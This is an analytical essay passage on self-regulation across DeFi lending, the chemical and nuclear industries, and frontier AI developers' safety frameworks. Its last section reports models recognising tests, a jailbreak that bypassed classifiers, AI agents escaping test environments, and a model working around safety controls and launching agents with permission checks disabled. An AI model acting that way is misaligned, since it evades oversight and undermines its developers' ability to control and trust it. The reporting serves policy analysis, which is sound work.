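Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, gave a different account in the same forum thread. He said Chaos Labs had asked to be the only risk manager, to make its own vaults the exclusive default in Aave's deals with businesses, and to have a guaranteed role for its price oracles in new deployments. Aave Labs refused all three. yyctrader's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding* also reports his claims that nobody had yet audited the vaults and that Chaos Labs was already winding down its work for other protocols. He would have considered $8 million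 only if Chaos Labs had demonstrated the extra workload.

Goldberg compared his firm's 2% with the 6–10% of revenue that he said banks spend on risk and compliance. But the 2% excludes what Aave paid its auditors and LlamaRisk, and a bank's compliance budget covers work that Chaos Labs did not do, such as checking customers' identities. A forum member pointed out that the firm had promised in August 2023 not to ask for further increases, however many markets Aave added. Aave later grew to more than 250 markets on 19 blockchains.

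Even so, the budget was probably too small. LlamaRisk, the remaining firm, offered in *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) to take over all of Chaos Labs' work but said it would need substantially more money. LlamaRisk had an interest in asking, but both firms that knew the job had now said it needed a larger budget.

Kulechov had a stronger case on exclusivity. A firm that set the collateral limits, supplied the prices and ran the vaults would be judging its own products, with no second risk manager to correct it. Yet Aave still ended up with only one outside risk manager. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs each took one of the two keys needed to change risk settings by hand. When a forum member asked about conflicts of interest, LlamaRisk replied that BGD and Chaos Labs had previously held the keys the same way. But BGD was a contractor, while Aave Labs was launching V4 and had more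 to gain from its growth.

Chaos Labs stopped publishing automated updates two days after its announcement, and LlamaRisk had to start setting the same limits manually. Aave did not own the software. The software was an improvised safeguard, however sophisticated, because one contractor could switch it off.

Nobody had clearly settled who should pay for a risk manager's mistakes, either. LlamaRisk estimates that Chaos Labs' oracle error in March caused 47 wrongful liquidations and cost borrowers about $1.03 million. Goldberg had promised that borrowers would get refunds. According to a forum member, liquidators gained 512 ether, of which Aave recovered 141, and the DAO would pay the rest. Goldberg's fear of unlimited liability was reasonable, but if the forum member is right, Aave's token holders bore most of the cost of their contractor's error.

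### How curators earn their fees

A curator has more freedom than Aave's risk managers. Cahill's *Crypto Vaults and On-Chain Lending* (2026) describes a vault as a pool of users' crypto-assets, usually stablecoins, that a curator invests to earn a return. The curator often lends these assets through a protocol such as Morpho and chooses which collateral to accept.

Curators usually take a percentage of the interest their vaults earn. Suppose a vault holds $100 million and its curator takes 10%. Safe loans at 4% earn the curator $400,000 a year, and riskier loans at 8% earn it $800,000. If the riskier loans have a one-in-ten chance each year of losing half the deposits, depositors gain $3.6 million a year in extra interest after fees but lose an average of $5 million a year. The curator still earns more by taking the risk, unless it expects a loss to drive away enough future business.

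In November 2025, Stream Finance, which issued a dollar token called xUSD, announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million of its assets. Stream stopped withdrawals, and xUSD lost more than half its value within a day. Several curators had accepted xUSD as collateral from borrowers who paid attractive rates. Yields and More, a group of independent analysts, traced about $285 million of debt linked to Stream across several lending protocols. Elixir had lent Stream more than half of the backing for its own dollar token and had to wind the token down.

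Some of the lending markets used oracles with a fixed price for xUSD. A fixed price can protect borrowers from liquidation during a brief dip, and makes a vault look steady. But when xUSD collapsed, the smart contracts still classed the loans as sound, so liquidators could not act. Critics had publicly warned about Stream's heavy borrowing days earlier.

Vaults that had avoided xUSD and related tokens were largely unharmed, which is an advantage of separate vaults over a single pool. Their curators could also use that record to attract deposits. But reputation disciplines curators slowly, because a depositor comparing two vaults can see the interest rates immediately and may not learn about the difference in risk until one of them fails.

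A curator would have a stronger reason to be careful if it had to absorb the first losses, as a clearing house does with its own capital once the defaulter's money runs out. In the example above, a curator responsible for the first $5 million of losses would lose $500,000 a year on average from the riskier loans, more than the extra $400,000 it would earn in fees. Depositors could demand such terms without a change in the law, but small depositors cannot easily negotiate as a group.

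### Shared services and free riding

The Security Alliance (SEAL) is a nonprofit that grew out of the informal groups DeFi engineers used to form during thefts. It runs a free 24-hour emergency hotline, SEAL 911, gathers intelligence about attackers, and organises drills. Its Safe Harbor agreement lets a protocol authorise friendly hackers in advance to rescue funds during an attack. SEAL's contributors worked on 85 cases in one week of November 2026, involving losses of over $38 million, according to Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*.

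That month SEAL was struggling to raise money for three other projects: threat intelligence, a public record of protocols' audits, and security standards. It wanted $370,000 from a funding round that had opened in mid-September, but more than two months later it had received $206. Publicity raised the total to about $47,000. Each project still fell short of the 25% it needed to qualify for further money from a fund created with ether left over from The DAO. SEAL complained that the gratitude it received ("thank you so much, you saved us") was not reflected in its donations.

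The round did not cover SEAL's hotline, and its regular donors include the Ethereum Foundation and the investment firms a16z and Paradigm, so the shortfall did not mean SEAL was about to close. But the $370,000 it wanted was only about 1% of the losses in that week's cases.

This is an example of free riding, in which people benefit from a service without helping to pay for it. Suppose threat intelligence costs $370,000 a year and saves each of 20 protocols $50,000. Together they gain $1 million, so the service is worth buying. But none gains enough to buy it alone, and each can read the warnings whether or not it contributes. If all 20 split the cost, each can save its $18,500 share by dropping out, and will still get the warnings if the others keep paying.

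A clearing house avoids this problem by requiring every member bank to pay into the default fund. SEAL could similarly refuse to help protocols that have not contributed. But a thief who robs one protocol may use the stolen tokens as collateral at another, as happened with rsETH, so refusing help could also harm protocols that have paid.

Certification is easier to fund because projects that want a certificate can be charged for the assessment. In November 2025, SEAL published draft standards for operational security, such as the handling of signing keys. The security company Dedaub now assesses clients against SEAL's framework. Bonuccelli reports in *Beyond the Audit* that operational failures caused 77% of losses in Dedaub's sample for 2025 but 34% in the first eight months of 2026, which may mean projects are improving. Dedaub sells the assessments and used AI to classify the incidents,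 so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

S&P Global Ratings started assessing lending vaults in October 2026, using grades similar to its credit ratings. According to Morningstar's *S&P Global Ratings to Start Assessing Digital Vaults* (2026), a grade of AAA(v) means depositors are very unlikely to suffer losses, even in a stressed market. S&P's analysts consider the collateral, the protocol, the blockchain and the curator's abilities. Vaults held about $10 billion in September 2026, up from $1.5 billion two years earlier, so demand for an outside opinion is likely to grow.

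Andrew O'Neill, who leads S&P's work on digital assets, said vault losses had generally followed a hack of an asset used as collateral. Stream's losses began with a fund manager, so analysts also need to examine what backs a token. Depositors can also use a published grade without paying for it. Credit rating agencies dealt with this problem by charging the issuers they rated, and before 2008 they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. S&P would face the same conflict of interest if curators paid for its vault assessments.

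Cover providers are the closest equivalent to insurers in DeFi. The best known is Nexus Mutual, a British mutual that started in 2019. Members can buy cover against the failure of a particular protocol. Other members back that cover by staking tokens, which they can lose if there are claims. Members also have discretion over whether to pay each claim, so a buyer has weaker rights than an ordinary insurer's customer. Estimates have generally put the share of DeFi deposits with such cover at no more than about 2%.

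Few people buy cover, partly because of its price. If a stablecoin deposit earns 5% and cover costs 2%, a depositor who buys it gives up two-fifths of the return. Rescues also reduce demand. The firms that made up the shortfall in rsETH helped depositors with or without cover. A depositor who expects such help has less reason to pay for protection, so each rescue can reduce the money set aside for the next loss.

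### Whom could a rule bind?

A government could end free riding by making every protocol contribute to a common fund, as banks must for deposit insurance, but it would need to know whom to bill for each protocol.

In September 2022 the CFTC tested whether a DAO can be held to account. A company called bZeroX had run a protocol for leveraged trading before handing control to an organisation later named Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC, the founders had told users that the transfer would make the protocol "enforcement-proof". The company and its two founders agreed to pay $250,000. The agency also sued the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted, and delivered the court papers through the DAO's online forum and the help chat on its website. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 a federal judge in California ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut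 down its website.

CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the decision to define the DAO by who had voted. Under that definition, holders join the association only by voting, even if they vote for stricter collateral rules, which could discourage the people most willing to take responsibility. The judgment was against the DAO itself, so the court did not have to decide what any individual voter owed.

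Private lawsuits could go further. After a thief tricked a developer of the same protocol into revealing its keys, users sued for negligence. They argued that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner is liable for all of the group's debts. In March 2023 another federal judge in California let the claim proceed against some of the defendants, without deciding whether it was correct. Goldberg's complaint about undefined liability has some basis, since a court might hold a few wealthy token holders liable for all of the depositors' losses or might hold nobody liable.

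In December 2023 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published nine recommendations for DeFi. It advised regulators to identify the "responsible persons", meaning people or firms with control or sufficient influence over a service, regardless of labels. Regulators should then hold them to standards on conflicts of interest, disclosure and operational risk. The recommendations bind only where national authorities adopt them.

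The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023, takes a different approach. It does not apply to services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, but does not define full decentralisation. DL News' *The Guidance* raises the question of whether any fully decentralised protocols exist. MiCA also leaves out crypto lending, so a lending protocol could avoid most of MiCA's duties even if someone obviously controlled it.

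In the United States, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has come closer to identifying the people who do risk work. According to *SEC Commissioner Peirce Warns Crypto Activities May Trigger Securities Laws*, she warned in July 2026 that securities law might apply to people who choose a vault's investments, or who set interest rates, loan limits and liquidation thresholds for lending on a blockchain. The warning covers curators and could extend to risk managers such as LlamaRisk.

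The answer would depend on how each vault worked. A vault might be an investment contract if users expected to profit from the curator's efforts, or an investment company if it held securities. A curator might also be an investment adviser, and American law requires advisers to act in their clients' interest. That duty would partly answer Goldberg's question about what a curator owes. These categories would be harder to apply to a vault that followed fixed code and left no decisions to anyone.

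Peirce's statement is one commissioner's view and creates no new duty. The law firm McGuireWoods advises clients to document what the law and the SEC's enforcement policy were when they acted, and calls the agency's record of dismissed cases an asset. The SEC may also soon loosen its rules. In November 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked it to withdraw two crypto measures that they said would weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

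### The CLARITY Act

The main American proposal is the CLARITY Act, which would divide the regulation of crypto-assets between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, short of the 60 votes the bill needed to proceed. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it.

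The CLARITY Act had stalled over officials' crypto holdings and interest on stablecoins, according to *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it is still pending. Two House Democrats have since raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

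Under the Senate version, a trading protocol would not count as decentralised if one person, or a group acting together, could control it or materially change how it worked. According to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026), the September text would have required these protocols to register with the CFTC.

The US Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) describes the July text, under which neither token-holder governance by itself nor limited emergency powers that no single actor dominated would count as a group in control. Exchanges and brokers would need risk management programmes before they could send trades to a DeFi protocol. Developers could volunteer for a cybersecurity review under standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Projects that passed could display a seal,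 which federal agencies would treat as evidence of good faith.

Little of this would have helped with Aave's problems. The control test covers trading protocols, but Aave is a lending protocol, and the bill mainly requires studies of DeFi credit. The Senate's summary doesn't list any requirement that a protocol keep a backstop fund or hire an independent risk manager. The bill also wouldn't exempt vaults and their managers from securities law, according to Debevoise's *SEC Commissioner Warns Crypto Industry That Yield-Generating Activities May Trigger Securities Laws* (2026), so Peirce's questions would remain.

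The bill does include one protection that helped the derivatives market grow. It would exempt digital commodity trades from the normal bankruptcy process. Congress gave swaps a similar exemption in 1990, long before the law required dealers to clear trades or post margin.

### Should governments wait?

Many supporters of DeFi worry that an early mandate would punish people who only write software. The Senate Banking Committee's *The CLARITY Act Protects Software Developers While Promoting Responsible DeFi Innovation* defends protections for developers who do not control customers' funds. If nobody can change a smart contract after its release, its author cannot obey an order to raise the collateral requirement. Liability for what strangers do with published code could also restrict free speech, which Peirce says any SEC analysis must respect. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, welcomed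 the bill in *Reacting to the Latest Senate Clarity Act Text* (2026) because it kept these protections.

This is a good argument for protecting people who write code that nobody can change. It does not apply to a curator that moves deposits between loans, or to the two named companies that hold the keys to Aave's risk settings. A legislature could attach duties to such powers, for example by requiring anyone who can change a collateral limit to test the change first and disclose any conflict of interest.

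Some protocols would still be difficult to regulate this way because many of their top voters are anonymous. A control test also gives a team a reason to spread its powers among people who are harder to find, or to give up the power to freeze a market in an emergency. The Senate bill's exception for emergency powers would reduce the incentive to give up the freeze power, but teams would still have a reason to spread their powers around.

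Early rules can also lock in poor standards. If a law in 2021 had required every lending protocol to copy Aave's first backstop fund, Aave might have been unable to replace that weak design in 2025. A law that required only code audits would have done little about stolen keys. Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring a result and leaving firms some choice of method, as the Basel margin standard does. Choosing that result is harder for DeFi, because years of price data cannot predict how often someone will steal a key.

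Regulation also risks driving business abroad, as it did when Greenspan worried about losing the swap market to London. But Senator Cynthia Lummis used the same concern to argue for legislation, saying the CLARITY Act would let the United States write the rules instead of leaving them to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. A protocol's developers can move more easily than its depositors can, but even if they leave, a government can still regulate the exchanges and websites its residents use to reach the protocol.

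A narrow mandate could even help risk managers if it required them to meet a defined standard of care and, in return, limited what they owe for honest mistakes. A firm like Chaos Labs could then price and insure its liability. But depositors would bear any losses above the limit, so they would need a backstop fund that protocols had to finance in advance.

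## Do voluntary industry programmes work without sanctions?

Voluntary programmes without sanctions seem to work best when firms already have reasons to follow them. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, did not cut pollution faster than other firms, but they probably had fewer serious accidents. The American nuclear industry's programme has a better reputation, and it was backed by a regulator.

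### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies had reason to worry about careless competitors. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

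In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters from pollution to emergency planning. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The codes required companies to make an effort but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the lack of sanctions, since it often restricts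 the penalties that rival firms can impose on one another.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical's toxicity by the size of spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

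They then estimated, for each year and line of business, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate. So a member did not score badly merely because it ran large plants or was in a heavily polluting line of business.

In 1990 the 130 members were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier for their size and line of business. Over the next six years, their scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores. The pattern was similar for total emissions. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

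King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded poor performers from outside pressure. When clean and dirty firms belong to the same programme, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and a firm facing a lawsuit can cite its membership as evidence of care. Poor performers then have less reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

The data support only part of this explanation. Dirty firms were overrepresented from the start, but many probably did not join for cover, because the association required its existing members to adopt the programme. King and Lenox also found that dirty firms did not rush to join later. The difference in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms, though that test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

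A firm's decision to join may also depend on how hard it is for the firm to reduce pollution, which would distort a simple comparison of members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using conditions at a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to belong too. But that pressure does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

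Membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase would have cancelled between three and four years of reductions.

This method assumes that Dow cannot use what it learns in New Jersey to reduce pollution more cheaply in Louisiana. The estimate also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in only some tests. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

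### Why accidents were different

The same two researchers found a benefit when they studied accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, according to their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

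The size of the benefit is uncertain. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by encouraging firms to join, but a firm under such pressure might also improve its safety procedures.

Self-interest probably explains why members did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and close its plant, so the company gains from learning how to prevent one. Legal emissions do the company much less harm because they mostly affect other people. Neither study tests this explanation, but it fits the history of derivatives, where dealers readily adopted a standard contract that helped them and left margin to negotiation.

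Responsible Care later became stricter. In 2002 the industry responded to criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every member needed independent certification from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

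King and Lenox could check members' performance only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### Nuclear inspectors and the regulator behind them

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title fits the companies' position because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

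The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every American nuclear plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger hostile to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. He also stresses the role of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies in effect insure one another against a major accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Members of a clearing house have a similar reason to care about one another's trading. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, plants have little real choice about joining.

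King and Lenox give the regulator more credit than Devanney does, citing Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessments to the NRC, which could then carry out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored INPO's advice therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment. SEAL's contributors in DeFi also have practical expertise, but no regulator can close a protocol that ignores them.

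The NRC did not always use its power. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) reported that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing at 62 or more plants, though the NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. The group was campaigning for stricter oversight, but its figures suggest that even an industry with INPO and a federal regulator could leave known problems unfixed for years.

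INPO's contribution is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, almost every firm tends to join a programme at about the same time, so researchers have few non-members for comparison. Tougher regulation could also explain improvements after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements, whose activists learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

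Nuclear companies were also easier to organise than chemical companies. There were fewer of them, and regulation limited competition, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a cheaper rival.

### Which failures teach?

Bhopal and Three Mile Island each prompted a new programme, but firms learn more from some failures than from others. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons of failure for longer. How much they learned depended on their previous experience and the size of the failure.

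Rocket failures are unusually hard to ignore. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months of the 2003 space shuttle Columbia disaster. Most firms cannot afford many failures of that kind. Madsen suggests learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes, according to Bethany Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*.

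For airlines, the variety of causes matters. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, sorted the causes of 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997 into 23 categories. They measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. If all the causes are of one kind, H is 0. If they are split equally among four kinds, H is 1.39. The researchers calculated this for each event and averaged it over an airline's recent events, giving older ones less weight. When the average was 0.23 higher, the airline later had about 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. The overall average was 4.07.

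An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety can help. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace engine covers. The errors looked unrelated until the airline realised that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying to keep flights on time. After only one of these accidents, managers might just have blamed the person involved.

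Repeating the same kind of error generally did not make it less common later, except in accidents with a single cause, where the lesson was presumably easier to see.

The airlines' lessons also seemed to fade. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted best when it counted only the previous three years and weighted the latest year three times as heavily as the earliest. But other periods produced similar results, so three years is only a rough estimate of how long the lessons last.

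### Do firms learn from one another's failures?

Firms do not reliably act on one another's warnings. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had not made them.

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines flying many types of aircraft had fewer accidents as the industry gained experience. Airlines with simpler fleets benefited more from variety in their own accidents. This could mean the more complex airlines learned from their rivals, perhaps because they had departments to analyse industry data. But the researchers measured industry experience by the total distance all airlines had flown. Technology and regulation changed as that total grew, so either could explain the improvement.

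The usual way of measuring learning from failure can also mislead. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. They then applied a common test, which predicts each result from the total numbers of past successes and failures. Across many such simulations, the test wrongly found a significant effect roughly half the time, compared with 5% for a sound test.

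The error arises because a run of successes usually ends in a failure. Suppose a rocket first fails on its 11th launch. Of its first 11 launches, the one that failed had the most successes before it. The failure count then rises by one, and a new run of successes begins. The test therefore makes past successes seem to raise the risk of failure and past failures seem to lower it, even when every result is random.

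Bennett and Snyder list the rocket and airline studies among those that used similar methods, though they say this does not necessarily refute the studies. The committee that gave their paper an award said the flaw had shaped "an entire literature's conclusions" (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Haunschild and Sullivan's result on variety is probably less vulnerable to the flaw, because it concerns the causes of recent accidents rather than a running total of failures.

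Bennett and Snyder used an improved test and found no evidence of learning in more than 111,000 American liver transplants. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was more likely to die too. But they looked only at the next ten transplants, about three months at the average pace, and could have missed lessons that took longer to apply.

Some lessons may never be shared because employees fear blame. Bennett and Snyder quote the researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations truly deserved blame. They usually said 2–5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70–90% as blameworthy, which gives employees good reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

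### What effective programmes have in common

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found voluntary environmental programmes effective, ineffective or even counterproductive. King's summary for the Tuck School of Business suggests that a programme's design matters. Effective programmes use campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and check compliance impartially, often through outsiders. They also give members a forum for changing the rules.

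INPO had both expert inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings, while Responsible Care originally had neither. The derivatives dealers' commitments of 2005 also fit King's description, since supervisors could count the unconfirmed trades and order the dealers to make changes. Having few firms helped in both derivatives and nuclear power, so it is hard to tell how well the same design would work in a larger and more competitive industry.

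The threat of regulation can also weaken as a programme gains public trust. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes avoiding government intervention as one motive for self-regulation, so members may have less reason to keep their promises if the programme persuades legislators that a law is unnecessary. Inspections can reduce this danger, but only if inspectors can still report to someone with the power to act.

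## How far have AI developers' deployment practices come?

AI developers have made the most progress in testing models before release and controlling who can use the most dangerous abilities, and less in making binding commitments and giving outsiders the power to overrule them. Laws in the European Union and California have begun to make some voluntary practices mandatory, but they do not create a fund for people harmed by a model.

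### How developers decide whether to release a model

Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI.

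Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are for AI systems that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, the third is for systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth is for systems that could automate research, starting with AI research. A model that reaches the first weapons threshold must have protections such as classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

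Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes considerable judgement. In one exercise, expert teams worked on difficult scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed its conclusion.

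Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that a stronger model is available before they finish. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in such cases despite the uncertainty.

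Models can also notice that they are being tested. During an audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has not reported whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Margin models avoid this problem because studying past prices does not change them.

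The threshold for automating AI research is the most disputed. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, so that effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean making two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

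METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR's estimate may not measure quite the same thing as the threshold, since under Anthropic's policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. But because the estimate is so close to the threshold, it matters that Anthropic currently decides whether its own models have crossed it.

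### What outsiders can check

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company ran most of the tests itself. METR also tested the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated research was low.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned AI on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. This gives critics specific claims to challenge, which a general assurance of safety would not.

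AI developers' reports can contain bad news. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Outside review of these reports is mostly optional. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the company has removed so much information that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has passed that threshold, so it partly decides whether a review is required. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has also been able to request a review.

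The policy has sensible rules for choosing reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation should not depend on AI companies for all its revenue. The trust must approve them. But reviewers have 30 days to comment after Anthropic sends them a report, so their criticism may arrive after the company has made its decision. Anthropic says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work.

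### Who gets access, and who can withdraw it

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is more permissive in those fields. When Fable's classifiers flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead.

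This arrangement lets a developer release most of a model's abilities without giving everyone the most dangerous ones. It has also let Anthropic move quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company first considered models of this class so disruptive that it gave only a handful of organisations access, but released a public version less than three months later. When Anthropic launched that version, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests but said they would affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

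Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both versions after a US government directive on export controls, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned around the beginning of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

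A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts to bypass it can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also need to monitor for repeated attempts and block the users who make them.

Anthropic keeps data from Fable users for 30 days by default so that it can monitor their conversations. Some business customers do not want Anthropic to store their data at all, so it is building a system to monitor conversations stored on the customer's own computers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, eligible customers can use the model without data retention until that system is ready. There are good privacy reasons for this exception, but it also relaxes a safeguard for customers who found it inconvenient.

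Anthropic also monitors its own use of the models. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety controls or started other agents with their permission checks turned off. The model seemed to be trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. But when a company uses a model heavily, even a rate of one in 10,000 can mean many incidents.

### Can a developer bind itself?

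Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry.

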